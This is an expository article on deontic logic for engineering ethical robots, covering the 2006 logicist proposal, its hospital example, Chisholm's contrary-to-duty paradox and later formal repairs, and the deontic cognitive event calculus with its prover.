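# Deontic logic and the logicist approach to engineering ethically correct robots

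## The 2006 proposal that a robot act only on proof of permission

Deontic logic extends ordinary logic with symbols for obligation, permission and prohibition ("ought", "may" and "must not"), so that one can work out what follows from a set of rules about conduct. The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright founded the modern field in 1951, and researchers have since applied it to legal reasoning, argumentation and groups of interacting software agents.

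Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006), three researchers at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York State, proposed requiring robots to perform only actions that "can be proved ethically permissible in a human-selected deontic logic". In *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, they asked how people can know in advance that a robot in a hospital or on a battlefield will keep to an ethical code chosen by its human overseers. They preferred proof to testing because success on past trials does not guarantee success on the next one. The proposal belongs to the logicist tradition in artificial intelligence, in which engineers write a machine's information as formulas and the machine deduces its decisions from them.

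### Proof, obligation and ideal worlds

A proof is a finite series of steps, each of which is a premise or follows from earlier steps by a stated rule. "Γ ⊢ P" means that P is provable from the premises Γ, and "Γ ⊬ P" means that it is not. Logicians usually show that P is not provable by describing a counter-model, a situation in which everything in Γ is true and P is false. Bringsjord and colleagues want human overseers to read the proofs, so they use natural deduction, which resembles the way mathematicians argue. To prove that "p implies q" yields "not-q implies not-p", one assumes p → q and ¬q, then supposes p. Together, p and p → q imply q, which contradicts ¬q, so p must be false.

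Standard deontic logic (SDL) is the simplest common deontic logic. It has a single operator, O, where OP means "it ought to be that P". It has three axiom schemas:

- every tautology of ordinary propositional logic
- O(P → Q) → (OP → OQ)
- OP → ¬O¬P

The logic also has two rules of inference. Modus ponens leads from P and P → Q to Q. The other rule turns any theorem P into the theorem OP. It applies only to what can be proved in the logic without further premises, so it does not allow a step from "P is true" to "P ought to be".

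P is forbidden when O¬P holds and permissible when ¬O¬P holds, so the third axiom means that whatever is obligatory is also permissible. Logicians usually explain O through possible worlds. Each world has a set of worlds that are morally ideal relative to it. OP is true when P holds in all of these ideal worlds, and P is permissible when it holds in at least one. The third axiom ensures that the set is never empty. The actual world need not belong to the set, because people and robots can fail to do what they ought, so SDL has no rule leading from OP to P.

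A robot that must prove an action is permitted before taking it is more restricted than one that only avoids actions it can prove are forbidden. If a code contains no rule that bears on an action P, neither O¬P (P is forbidden) nor ¬O¬P (P is permitted) follows from it, so under the 2006 proposal the robot may not take that action.

### Operators for agents

SDL contains no agents. "It ought to be that the patient receives pain relief" leaves open which robot has the duty, or whether anyone does. Horty (1996), in *Agency and obligation*, argued that what an agent ought to do differs from what it ought to be that the agent does, and designed an operator for the former. He built it on a logic of "seeing to it that", known as STIT. An agent in this logic faces several choices, and each choice leaves open a number of possible courses of events, because other agents are choosing too. Two operators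 matter for robots:

- Δₐ P, "agent a sees to it that P", is true when P holds in every course of events that a's choice leaves open.
- ⊙ₐ P, "agent a ought to see to it that P", depends on a ranking of courses of events by value. One choice dominates another if it does at least as well against every combination of the other agents' choices, and the reverse does not hold. When choices are finite in number, a ought to see to it that P if every undominated choice guarantees P.

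The second definition ties obligation to ability. Van Berkel and Lyon (2026), in *The Varieties of Ought-implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic*, give the example of a lunar eclipse, which is possible but which no agent should have to bring about. In Horty's logic, if a ought to see to it that P, then a has an available choice that guarantees P, so no such duty can arise.

*Utilitarian Deontic Logic* (Murakami, 2004) gives axioms for a version of this logic. Her version is decidable, meaning that a procedure can always determine whether a formula is a theorem. Bringsjord's group adopted it. According to *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2019), the same three researchers had presented natural deduction rules for it in 2005 and run them in Athena, an interactive theorem prover.

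### From a code to a decision

Overseers first choose an ethical code. It may be utilitarian, Kantian, or based on divine command, or it may combine theories. Bringsjord and colleagues imagine, for example, a code with utilitarian rules for painkiller doses and duty-based rules for mercy killing. The code must also include specific rulings, such as which medical procedures are permissible in which circumstances. Engineers then translate the code into formulas of a chosen logic.

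Two more sets of formulas go with the code. An "ethics-free ontology" supplies the vocabulary for times, events, patients and medications, along with general truths about them, such as that "later than" is transitive. A description of the domain adds particulars such as the hospital's floor plan. The group estimated that the three sets would total at most four million formulas, which it thought the reasoning programs of 2006 could already handle fast enough.

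Before acting, the robot searches for a proof that the action is permissible. Bringsjord's (2006) slides, *Powerful, Immoral Robots Loom ... Logic to the Rescue!*, require such a proof for every action, and every proof must be expressible in plain English. When the automated search doesn't settle the question, the robot suspends its behaviour and calls its overseers, who work on it with an interactive prover such as Athena.

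Bringsjord justified the human role by calling machines "such dim reasoners", a judgement of its time, but a mathematical reason for that role holds up better today. Murakami's logic is decidable, but a realistic code has to generalize over people, places and times. The usual language for such generalizations is first-order logic, which is undecidable. A program can find any first-order proof that exists, but it may run forever when there is none. A robot therefore needs a time limit, and "no verdict" will often mean only that it had not found a proof when time ran out.

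Bringsjord and colleagues want the finished system to ensure that robots take only permissible actions, and that they perform all the relevant actions that are obligatory for them, "subject to ties and conflicts among available actions". Suspending action helps a robot avoid impermissible actions but can stop it from performing obligatory ones. For example, a nursing robot might have to give a painkiller at three in the morning but be unable to establish by then that the dose is compatible with a new drug on the patient's chart. If it stops and calls for help and nobody answers for an hour, the patient goes without a dose that was due, even though the robot has done nothing impermissible.

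The suspended robot may even have done something impermissible, since the 2006 paper gives withholding pain medication as an example of an impermissible action. If the code counts an hour's pause as withholding, suspension violates both conditions. Designers could address this by writing a safe default for the waiting period into the code and proving beforehand that the default is permissible, but the paper includes no such provision.

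### The intensive-care example

The paper's worked example is set in an intensive-care unit in 2020. Robot R1 looks after patient H1, who is on life support and should gradually come off it as her strength returns. Robot R2 looks after H2, who is in fair condition but suffers extreme pain that only a very costly drug can control. The example involves two deliberately unsavoury actions. In *term*, R1 ends H1's life support without human authorization, to obtain organs for five people who will otherwise die soon. In *delay*, R2 withholds H2's medication to save the hospital money.

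Four codes are candidates. Their names are J, J*, O and O*, and here the letter O labels a code and has nothing to do with the operator of SDL. With ⊙₁ and Δ₁ for R1, and ⊙₂ and Δ₂ for R2, the formulas amount to this:

- J → ⊙₁ term. Under this harsh utilitarian code, R1 ought to end the life support.
- J* → (J ∧ ⊙₂ delay). This code contains J and adds that R2 ought to delay the drug. (The authors' English gloss assigns the duty to R1, evidently a slip, since their formula assigns it to R2.)
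- O → ⊙₂ ¬delay. Under this code, closer to common sense, R2 ought to see to it that there is no delay.
- O* → (O ∧ ⊙₁ ¬term). This code contains O and adds that R1 ought to see to it that life support continues.

Four more formulas assign a mark to each combination of actions by R1 and R2. If R1 sustains life support, the outcome is (+!!), the best, when R2 gives the drug and (−) when R2 delays. If R1 ends life support, the outcome is (−!) when R2 gives the drug and (−!!), the worst, when R2 delays. The marks are labels rather than numbers, so as not to suggest that only a utilitarian could rank the outcomes.

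The prover then supposes each code in turn and searches for a proof of (+!!).

| Code supposed | What it requires | Outcome if the robots comply | Is (+!!) provable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | R1 ends life support | (−!) or (−!!), depending on R2 | No |
| J* | R1 ends life support, R2 delays the drug | (−!!) | No |
| O | R2 gives the drug | (+!!) or (−!), depending on R1 | No |
| O* | R2 gives the drug, R1 sustains life support | (+!!) | Yes |

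Code O contains nothing objectionable, but it fails because it has no rule about life support, which leaves the best outcome possible but not guaranteed. An overseer who had checked only that each rule was humane would have missed this.

The queries compare whole codes and do not show a robot checking a particular action before performing it, which the one-sentence answer requires. That check is easy to add. Under O*, R1 ought to sustain life support, and whatever is obligatory is permissible, so R1 can prove that it may do so. Under J, the same reasoning would let R1 prove that it may end H1's life support. The method keeps the robot's conduct within its code, but the overseers must still choose a decent code.

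### The assumption that the robots comply

The proof of (+!!) from O* includes a step that does not follow from the codes. If O* is in force, R1 is obligated not to terminate life support (⊙₁ ¬term) and, because O* contains O, R2 is obligated not to delay the drug (⊙₂ ¬delay). The formula for the best outcome requires that the robots actually do these things (Δ₁ ¬term and Δ₂ ¬delay). In one counter-model, O* is in force and R2 gives the drug, but R1 switches off life support despite its obligation. All eight formulas about codes and outcomes are true, and the outcome is (−!).

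Bringsjord and colleagues exclude such cases with what they call a "natural and key assumption", that the robots meet all their "stringent" obligations. For either robot it has the form

⊙ₐ ⊙ₐ P → Δₐ P.

The authors assume that if a robot ought to see to it that it ought to see to it that P, then it does see to it that P. To explain stringency, they say that a duty to arrive at a meeting on time is less demanding than a duty to see to it that one has that duty. Murakami (2007), in *Utilitarian Deontic Logic and a Sequel*, also lists this conditional as the key assumption in her summary of the example.

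The codes, however, produce ordinary obligations, ⊙ₐ P, and the compliance assumption applies only to stringent ones. The 2006 paper discusses the step from ordinary to stringent obligations only briefly. It leaves the provability of stringency to human oversight and an interactive prover, and compares the formula to a theorem of modal logic, that whatever is possibly necessary is necessary. That comparison cannot justify the compliance assumption, because the theorem involves no agent and no action.

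The axioms for Horty's operator do close the gap between the two kinds of obligation. Write □P for "P is settled, whatever anyone now chooses" and ◇P for "P can still come about". Ramírez Abarca and Broersen list these three among their axioms:

- □P → ⊙ₐ P: whatever is settled counts, trivially, as something the agent ought to see to.
- □⊙ₐ P ∨ □¬⊙ₐ P: whether the agent has a given obligation is itself settled.
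- ⊙ₐ P → ◇Δₐ P: ought implies can.

If ⊙ₐ P holds, then □⊙ₐ P follows by the axiom that obligations are settled, and ⊙ₐ ⊙ₐ P follows by applying the axiom about settled matters to ⊙ₐ P. So every ordinary obligation is stringent. The converse also holds. If ⊙ₐ ⊙ₐ P, then by "ought implies can" the agent can bring it about that ⊙ₐ P. But nobody can bring about an obligation whose absence is settled, so ⊙ₐ P already holds.

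The step is therefore sound, but the distinction it was meant to bridge disappears, because ordinary and stringent obligations are equivalent in this logic. The key assumption then reduces to ⊙ₐ P → Δₐ P, which means that each robot does everything it ought to do. This includes both conditions the method was meant to secure, since a robot that does everything it ought to do also refrains from everything it ought not to do. The example proves that O* leads to the best outcome if both robots obey it, which has not been shown for any of the other three codes, but it does not prove that the robots will obey.

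One can read the assumption more generously, as a specification for the engineers. If the robot's controller blocked every action without a proof of permission, part of the assumption would be true by construction. Evidence that the robot works this way would have to come from its controller, sensors and motors, none of which the hospital formulas describe. The paper concedes that human colleagues will sometimes fail in their duties, and that SDL produces a contradiction in Chisholm's paradox, a well-known case of this kind.

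### The same example in a simpler logic

Murakami had already cast doubt on how much the agent operators add. In her 2004 abstract, she reports that her version of Horty's logic does not differ essentially from SDL, because its deontic operators are "normal", meaning that they obey counterparts of SDL's second axiom and its rule for theorems. Familiar paradoxes of deontic logic therefore return. Murakami gives the example of Ross's paradox, in which a duty to post a letter implies a duty to post it or burn it.

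Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2014), in *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic*, rebuilt the hospital example in plain SDL. They made the robot's name part of an elementary statement, so "R1 ends life support" becomes a single unit, *t*, and "R2 delays the drug" another, *d*. Code O* then yields O¬t and O¬d. They also required the outcome formulas to hold in all ideal worlds, which gives O((¬t ∧ ¬d) → (+!!)). O(+!!) then follows by SDL's second axiom.

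The group confirmed this by machine. They translated the SDL formulas into a description logic, a type of logic common in structured databases of concepts, and then into the input format of Hyper, a first-order theorem prover. They added to the rules and code O* the claim that an outcome other than the best is permissible, and checked whether all of these could be true together. Hyper took 0.048 seconds to show that they could not, or 2.596 seconds including the final translation. Pellet, a program for description logics, took 2.548 seconds. Further tests showed that J, J* and O do not suffice for the best outcome, which matches the 2006 answers. *Automated Reasoning for Robot Ethics* (Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg, 2015), a short version of the work, repeats the encoding and the timings.

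The match is inexact. Furbach and colleagues ask whether the best outcome "will come to pass", but their test concerns ideal worlds, and O(+!!) means only that the best outcome ought to come about. Their formulas do not include the assumption that the robots do what they ought, and this weaker conclusion does not require it. Deriving (+!!) from O(+!!) would require adding that assumption, as in 2006.

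The re-encoding does show that the example hardly uses the richer logic. For instance, it doesn't use Horty's ranking of choices. If the paper's four marks were treated as Horty's values, the obligations would follow without any ethical code. R1 achieves a better result by sustaining life support whatever R2 does: (+!!) instead of (−!) if R2 gives the drug, and (−) instead of (−!!) if R2 delays. By the same comparison, R2 should give the drug. The paper instead stipulates each obligation.

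The distinction between refraining and preventing is also lost. In SDL, ¬t means that R1 does not end the life support, whereas Δ₁ ¬term in the 2006 version means that R1 guarantees that nobody does. If an intruder ended the life support, R1 would have met its duty under the SDL reading but failed it under the 2006 one.

Bringsjord and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they kept the example simple for a broad readership, and that Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to harm a human or to allow harm through inaction, would need more. Their sketch of that law says that for every robot x, human y and state of affairs p, if p is injurious to y, then x ought to see to it that p does not obtain. The sketch needs the agent operator because the duty covers harm that others cause. The operator also commits the sketch to the principle that "ought implies can".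 Read literally, the sketch therefore implies that every robot can prevent every injury to every human, which is contradicted by a single accident that one robot cannot prevent. A usable version would have to limit each robot's duty to the harms it can prevent.

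## What a robot should do once a duty has been broken

The 2006 proposal aims for robots that take only permissible actions and perform the obligatory ones. Bringsjord and colleagues admit in their conclusion that these two conditions make no provision for a situation that is already immoral. A robot still has to do something when it finds that a human colleague has missed a dose or skipped an operation.

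A robot that has broken a duty needs contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply only because another obligation has been violated. "If you have hurt your friend, you should apologise" is one, and the obligation to pay a fine for an overdue library book is another. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* explains that we need such obligations because most people neglect their duties from time to time, and it still matters what they do next.

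### Chisholm's four sentences

In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed that such rules are hard to formalize. Bringsjord and colleagues move his example to a hospital. Here *s* stands for "Jones performs lifesaving surgery" and *t* for "Jones tells the patient he is going to do so".

1. Os: it ought to be that Jones performs the surgery.
2. O(s → t): it ought to be that if Jones performs the surgery, he tells the patient.
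3. ¬s → O¬t: if Jones doesn't perform the surgery, he ought not to tell the patient that he will.
4. ¬s: Jones doesn't perform the surgery.

The authors would bet that this has actually happened somewhere. In SDL, however, the four sentences lead to a contradiction:

5. Os → Ot, from 2, by the axiom O(P → Q) → (OP → OQ).
6. Ot, from 1 and 5, by modus ponens.
7. O¬t, from 3 and 4, by modus ponens.
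8. ¬O¬t, from 6, by the axiom OP → ¬O¬P. This contradicts 7.

In classical logic every formula follows from a contradiction, so a robot with these four sentences among its premises can prove that any action is permissible. If the robot acts on whatever it can prove permissible, its reasoning no longer rules out any action. For example, if Jones skips an operation, a robot elsewhere in the hospital can prove that it may switch off a patient's life support. The software might not flag the problem, because many provers test a goal by adding its negation to the premises and searching for a contradiction. With these premises, they could find one whatever the goal was.

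Dropping the axiom OP → ¬O¬P removes the contradiction, but Ot and O¬t both remain. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that in the weaker logic, one such dilemma makes everything both obligatory and forbidden. A robot looking for a proof that an action is permitted would then find none for any action, and would do nothing.

### Why rewriting the conditionals fails

Sentences 2 and 3 look alike in English, but their formulas differ. In 2 the operator O covers the whole conditional, and in 3 it covers only the second half. Giving both the same form restores consistency but creates a problem, which the encyclopedia describes using a parallel example about a broken promise. The same problem arises in the Jones example.

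Intuitively, none of Chisholm's sentences follows from the others. For example, a hospital that tells its surgeons to operate has not yet told them what to say to patients if they don't. Changing sentence 2 to s → Ot would lose this independence. Propositional logic counts a conditional as true whenever its first half is false, so the new sentence would follow from 4 alone, as would "if Jones performs the surgery, he ought to rob the patient". Changing sentence 3 to O(¬s → ¬t) would also lose it. The new sentence would follow from 1, because Jones operates in every ideal world, which makes the conditional true in all of them.

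Rewriting sentence 2 creates another problem. Os and O¬t now both hold, and SDL combines them into O(s ∧ ¬t), so Jones ought to operate without telling the patient. Logicians call this kind of result the pragmatic oddity. In the promise example, one ought to keep the promise and also apologise for not keeping it.

### Ranking the possible worlds

A popular repair introduces a dyadic obligation, O(q/p), which means "given p, it ought to be that q". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox* describes Hansson's early account of its meaning, from 1969. Hansson ranks the possible worlds from better to worse, and O(q/p) is true when q holds in all the best worlds among those where p holds. A plain obligation Oq is the special case O(q/⊤), where ⊤ is always true and so imposes no condition.

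Jones's case needs four worlds:

| Rank | Does Jones operate? | Does he tell the patient he will? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No |
| 3 | No | No |
| 4 (worst) | No | Yes |

Chisholm's sentences now all hold together:

- O(s/⊤): in the best world of all, rank 1, Jones operates.
- O(t/s): the worlds with surgery are ranks 1 and 2, and in the better one he tells the patient.
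- O(¬t/¬s): the worlds without surgery are ranks 3 and 4, and in the better one he doesn't tell.
- ¬s: the actual world is rank 3 or rank 4, which has no effect on the ranking.

The sentences are also independent, as they should be. Exchanging ranks 3 and 4 makes O(¬t/¬s) false and leaves the other obligations true. Likewise, exchanging ranks 1 and 2 makes only O(t/s) false, and moving "neither" to the top makes only O(s/⊤) false.

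### From a conditional duty to an instruction

A robot still has to get from a conditional obligation to a plain one that it can act on. There are two patterns for this:

- Factual detachment: from p and O(q/p), derive Oq.
- Deontic detachment: from Op and O(q/p), derive Oq.

Using both factual and deontic detachment without restriction brings the paradox back, because the fact that Jones isn't operating yields O¬t and his duty to operate yields Ot. Each repair therefore gives up one of the two rules.

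The ranking account validates deontic detachment but not factual detachment. Jones tells the patient in the best world of all, so Ot holds even though he isn't going to operate. Ot is a poor guide to action here, because if Jones followed it without operating, he would end up in the worst of the four worlds.

Opponents of this view read a conditional duty as "if p, then Oq", with a stronger "if" than that of propositional logic. They keep factual detachment and give up deontic detachment, arguing that rules such as "if he operates, he tells" describe only ideal circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects with an example in which Doe is going to kill his mother and, if he does, ought to kill her gently. Factual detachment then makes the gentle killing obligatory, even though he can still avoid killing her.

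Many defenders of the ranking account accept a restricted form of factual detachment, in which p must be settled, meaning that nobody can now change it. Once surgery is no longer possible, ranks 1 and 2 drop out of the table, rank 3 becomes the best world left, and Jones ought not to tell the patient. Until then, he ought to operate and to say so. This is sensible, but it makes the robot's duty depend on a judgement about what is still possible. A robot that decides too early that the surgeon isn't coming will switch to the fallback rule while someone could still fulfil the original duty.

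Attaching times to the obligations doesn't remove the problem either. The encyclopedia cites an example from Prakken and Sergot in which a neighbourhood has three rules: there ought to be no dogs; if there are no dogs, there ought to be no warning signs; and if there are dogs, there ought to be warning signs. The neighbourhood does have dogs. This puzzle has the same structure as Chisholm's, but nobody acts in it and everything concerns the same moment.

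### The systems of Carmo and Jones

José Carmo and Andrew Jones have revised their logic for such cases several times since 1997. They distinguish what is fixed given the agents' decisions from what is fixed whatever the agents decide, and derive a different kind of obligation from each. If an agent has decided against surgery but could still perform it, the agent *ideally* ought to operate and tell the patient, but *actually* ought not to tell the patient. The logic expresses these two duties with different operators, so they don't contradict each other.

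The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the system with meeting a demanding list of requirements, including consistency, independence of the sentences, a way to record violations, and avoidance of the pragmatic oddity. It also raises the serious objection that, if actual obligations are the ones that guide action, merely deciding to break a promise replaces the duty to keep it with a duty to apologise. By the same reasoning, a nursing robot whose planner had chosen to skip a dose would no longer have an actual duty to give it.

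A newer result concerns the axioms themselves. Kjos-Hanssen (2026), in *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations*, derives an absurd duty from three axioms of the 2022 version. James is taking an exam with possible grades A, B, C, D and F. Given that he gets an A or a B, it ought to be an A, and given that he gets a C or a D, it ought to be a C. The derivation then runs as follows:

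1. Only the part of an obligation that falls within the context matters. So "A or C" is obligatory given A or B, and also given C or D.
2. Whatever is obligatory in two contexts is obligatory in their union. So "A or C" is obligatory given A, B, C or D.
3. An obligation persists in any narrower context where one can still fulfil it. So "A or C" is obligatory given B, C or D.
4. Within B, C or D, "A or C" amounts to C. So once an A is out of reach, James ought to get a C, even though a B is available.

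The mistake is in step 3. In the ranking account, the best grade among B, C and D is a B, so "A or C" stops being obligatory once an A is no longer possible, and the absurd conclusion does not follow. The flaw matters for robots because it appears when the best option has gone. If A is giving the right drug on time, B is giving it an hour late, C is giving a weaker drug and D is giving no drug, then under step 3 a robot that missed the scheduled time would have a duty to give the weaker drug even though the right one was still available.

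Kjos-Hanssen also classifies every finite model of the full 1997 system. Apart from models with no obligations or only trivial ones, each contains exactly one forbidden world, and the only real duty is to avoid it. Jones's duty to operate rules out two worlds, one in which he misleads the patient and one in which he says nothing, so no finite model of the system can represent his case with both still possible. The proof checker Lean has verified all of these results.

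### Answer sets and default rules

Two proposals from 2025 avoid special obligation operators. In one of them, *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP*, Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2025) argue that a formal treatment of broken duties should be simple, since people reason about them easily. They use answer set programming, in which a solver searches for sets of statements that satisfy all the rules of a program. They write each obligation as a constraint that rejects any set missing the required statement, and the program drops the constraint once someone has violated the obligation.

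In Chisholm's original story, Jones ought to go and help his neighbours, and if he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming. If he doesn't go, the program of Gupta and colleagues leaves one acceptable outcome, in which he doesn't tell them he is coming. This advice is correct and involves no contradiction, and the same method handles the example of the dogs and the warning signs.

The method works less well before the breach. If the program leaves open whether Jones goes, it accepts two outcomes: he goes and tells, or he does neither. Staying at home cancels the constraint it violates, so the duty to go excludes nothing, and a planner would have no reason to prefer going. The translation also gives O(Q → p) and Q → Op the same constraint, although, according to the paper, they differ in the world where Q is evaluated. A variant of the program derives a marker, "ignore_obligation", when Jones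 stays at home, which would at least give overseers a record. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's objection to an earlier solution of this kind, that Jones's duty has been violated but not cancelled, also applies here.

Piazza and Sabatini (2025), in *A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning*, treat norms as default rules, which license a conclusion unless a specified condition blocks it. In their version of the paradox, a manager ought to review a budget, ought to submit it for approval if she reviews it, and ought not to submit it if she doesn't. They also require every derived obligation to be consistent with the facts. If she doesn't review the budget, it follows in their calculus that she ought not to submit it. The duty to review remains provable only "under no factual assumption", and the two duties cannot be combined into one, which blocks the pragmatic oddity.

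This preserves more of the broken duty than the answer-set program does, because an overseer can compare the requirements before and after the facts came in. But it relies on factual detachment, and Piazza and Sabatini accept the conclusion that someone who kills ought to kill gently. The rule treats the killing as given, even if the killer could still stop.

Saint Croix and Thomason suggest that the paradox has no single solution because it combines several problems, including how plain "oughts" depend on context and how to formalize conditional ones. This would explain why no definitive solution has emerged since 1963. The two simple methods are consistent with this explanation, since both give sound advice about a breach that is already over but are weaker on one that somebody could still prevent.

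### Testing the logics on real rules

Engineers have many candidate logics and need a way to compare them on the same rules. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) presents a framework for this called LogiKEy. It translates deontic logics into higher-order logic, a very expressive general-purpose language, so that existing tools can work with them. One of these tools is Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant with automated provers and programs that search for counter-models. Users can revise the logic, the ethical or legal theory and the test cases separately, and they may change the logic after a bad result in a test case.

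The intended use resembles the 2006 proposal. An ethical reasoner assesses the actions a planner suggests, or at least the most critical ones, before the machine carries them out. The planner can use logic or a neural network. One case study by Benzmüller and colleagues applies contrary-to-duty reasoning to the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which requires that personal data be processed lawfully and that unlawfully processed data be erased. A smart home, which handles personal data continuously, would have to check its own compliance and determine what to do after a failure.

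The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, contains the same pattern. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (Lawniczak and Benzmüller, 2025) puts Article 20 into Chisholm's form. A high-risk AI system ought to comply with the regulation; if it doesn't comply, its provider ought to take corrective action; if it does comply, the provider must not take corrective action; and the system in question doesn't comply. According to a footnote, "need not" may be a better reading than "must not". On that reading, SDL no longer yields a contradiction, but it still yields the pragmatic oddity, a duty both to have a compliant system and to correct its non-compliance.

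Lawniczak encoded this case in Isabelle/HOL with Carmo and Jones's logic. The tools showed that the rules were consistent and proved that the provider ought to inform the authorities. As a test for the explosion that occurs in SDL, they also checked whether the rules implied a duty to "kill everyone", and found a counterexample. The encoded case has only one fallback, however, while Article 20 lists several: bring the system into conformity, withdraw it, disable it or recall it. Kjos-Hanssen's anomaly could appear with graded options like these.

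Other provisions are even harder to formalise. Under Article 36, if an organisation that certifies AI systems stops meeting its requirements, the authority that appointed it must restrict, suspend or withdraw its status, so one agent commits the breach and another has to respond. The authority must also investigate "without delay" when the organisation "no longer" qualifies. Strictly, the organisation had to meet the requirements before it was appointed, so a later lapse may not violate that duty at all. A logic without time cannot distinguish such a lapse from a failure to qualify before appointment.

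Lawniczak tried three ways of adding agents. The first was a logic of "seeing to it that" with time and obligation, but the model finder could not produce any model for it, presumably because all its models are infinite. The second extended Carmo and Jones's logic with a separate obligation operator for each type of agent. It could represent contrary-to-duty cases, but the model finder produced models with at most two possible worlds, half as many as in Jones's table. The third was a more flexible extension, with one operator that takes the agent as an input. It did not handle contrary-to-duty cases well, and the model finder produced models with only one world.

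Article 20 adds a further complication because its duty begins when a provider considers, or has reason to consider, that a system doesn't comply. None of these experiments covered duties that depend on what an agent believes or should believe. Bringsjord's laboratory later combined belief with an obligation operator that takes an agent, a time and a condition as arguments.

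## The deontic cognitive event calculus and the doctrine of double effect

The operators in the 2006 hospital example describe what robots do and what they ought to do. Many moral principles, including the doctrine of double effect, also depend on what an agent believes and intends. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, the doctrine sometimes permits a person to cause harm as a foreseen but unintended side effect of a good result, even if causing the same harm as a means to that result would be wrong. A program cannot apply this principle unless it can represent intentions.

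*On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler, 2019) lists what a logic needs to express such principles. It must combine operators for belief, intention and obligation, each with a time, because the intentions that matter are those the agent has when it acts. It needs quantifiers ("every", "some") to compare actions by their consequences. To model self-sacrifice, it must also express an agent's beliefs about itself as itself, since a robot may know that unit 7 is about to be crushed without realizing that it is unit 7.

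### Why "knows" cannot be an ordinary predicate

The simplest way to add knowledge would be to keep first-order logic and treat K ("knows") as one more predicate. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, show why this fails, using an agent *a* who is investigating a killing:

1. K(a, Killer(owner(knife))): *a* knows that the owner of the knife is the killer.
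2. ¬K(a, Killer(Moe)): *a* does not know that Moe is the killer.
3. Moe = owner(knife): Moe owns the knife.
4. K(a, Killer(Moe)), from 1 and 3. This contradicts 2.

The three premises can all be true, because *a* may not know whose knife it is. The error is in step 4. First-order logic lets a reasoner replace any name with another name for the same thing, but doing this inside a statement about what somebody knows can make a true statement false. The laboratory therefore treats knowledge, belief and intention as operators and blocks such replacements inside them.

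### Events, fluents and attitudes

The resulting logic is the deontic cognitive event calculus (DCEC). It is typed, so every term belongs to a category such as agent, moment, event, action type or fluent. A fluent is a condition that can hold at one moment but not another, such as "this person is dead". An action is an event that an agent carries out.

The core of DCEC is the event calculus, an existing first-order theory of change. Its formulas state that an event happens at a moment, that a fluent holds at a moment, or that an event initiates or terminates a fluent. DCEC adds operators, including these:

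| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| K(a, t, φ) | At time t, agent a knows that φ |
| B(a, t, φ) | At time t, a believes that φ |
| I(a, t, φ) | At time t, a intends that φ |
| P(a, t, φ) | At time t, a perceives that φ |
| O(a, t, φ, χ) | At time t, a ought to bring about χ if φ holds |

Inference rules give these operators their meaning. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord reject possible worlds, so DCEC has no counterpart to the ideal worlds of SDL or to Hansson's ranking. It also lacks counter-models, the usual way of showing that something is not provable.

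Some of the rules idealize. Agents believe everything that follows from their beliefs, which the authors think suits organizations better than people. Others are familiar: whatever an agent perceives it knows, and whatever it knows is true. Two rules lead from duty to action:

- If *a* believes φ, believes that it ought to bring about χ if φ, and really has that obligation, then *a* knows that it intends χ.
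- If *a* intends χ, then *a* later perceives χ.

*Counterfactual Conditionals in Quantified Modal Logic* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017), a follow-up, includes the second rule, with a note that it ignores agents who fail to carry out their intentions. Under the rules, an agent that is right about its duty intends to fulfil it and later perceives the deed. It therefore knows that the deed occurs, which implies that the deed does occur. The claim that robots do what they ought, which was an explicit assumption in 2006, follows from the rules in this version of DCEC for any agent that recognizes its duties.

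### Chisholm's sentences in the calculus

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord write that their dyadic operator blocks the standard list of SDL's contradictions, "and beyond". They don't work through Chisholm's case, but it is easy to test in the small fragment of DCEC that Govindarajulu and colleagues published in 2019. The fragment replaces intentions with goals. If an agent believes φ and believes that it ought to bring about χ if φ, then χ becomes its goal.

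Suppose that Jones believes he won't operate and accepts all three of his obligations:

- He ought to operate, on a condition that is always true. He believes the condition, so "operate" becomes a goal.
- If he operates, he ought to tell the patient. He doesn't believe that he will operate, so no goal follows.
- If he doesn't operate, he ought not to tell the patient. He believes that he won't operate, so "do not tell" becomes a goal.

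The two goals don't contradict each other, so the authors' claim holds here. However, the goal of operating conflicts with Jones's belief that he won't. A planner that achieved both goals would have Jones operate on a patient whom nobody had told, which resembles the pragmatic oddity. Beliefs also carry forward in time, and the fragment has no rule for withdrawing them. If Jones changed his mind, he would therefore believe both that he will operate and that he won't, and would acquire the goals of telling and not telling.

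The 2017 rules give a worse result, because they cannot consistently describe somebody who knowingly breaks a duty. If Jones has a duty to operate and knows it, but doesn't operate, the rules linking duty to action still prove that he does. The obligation operator doesn't cause this contradiction, and dropping the rule that intentions always succeed removes it.

### How ShadowProver searches for a proof

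The laboratory's theorem prover for DCEC, ShadowProver, relies on an ordinary first-order prover called SNARK. Treating operators as predicates would be fast but would bring back the knife-owner contradiction. Writing all of DCEC's rules into first-order logic would be accurate but can be very slow. ShadowProver instead repeats a loop:

1. Replace each formula that begins with a modal operator, such as K or B, with a single atom, its "shadow".
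2. Give the result to the first-order prover, and stop if it finds a proof.
3. Otherwise, return to the original formulas, apply the modal rules, reason forward inside each agent's beliefs, and add whatever follows.
4. Start again with the larger set, or report failure if there was nothing to add.

In the knife example, K(a, Killer(owner(knife))) becomes an atom *p* and K(a, Killer(Moe)) becomes an atom *q*. The prover still has the premise that Moe owns the knife, but *p* no longer contains a term the prover could replace.

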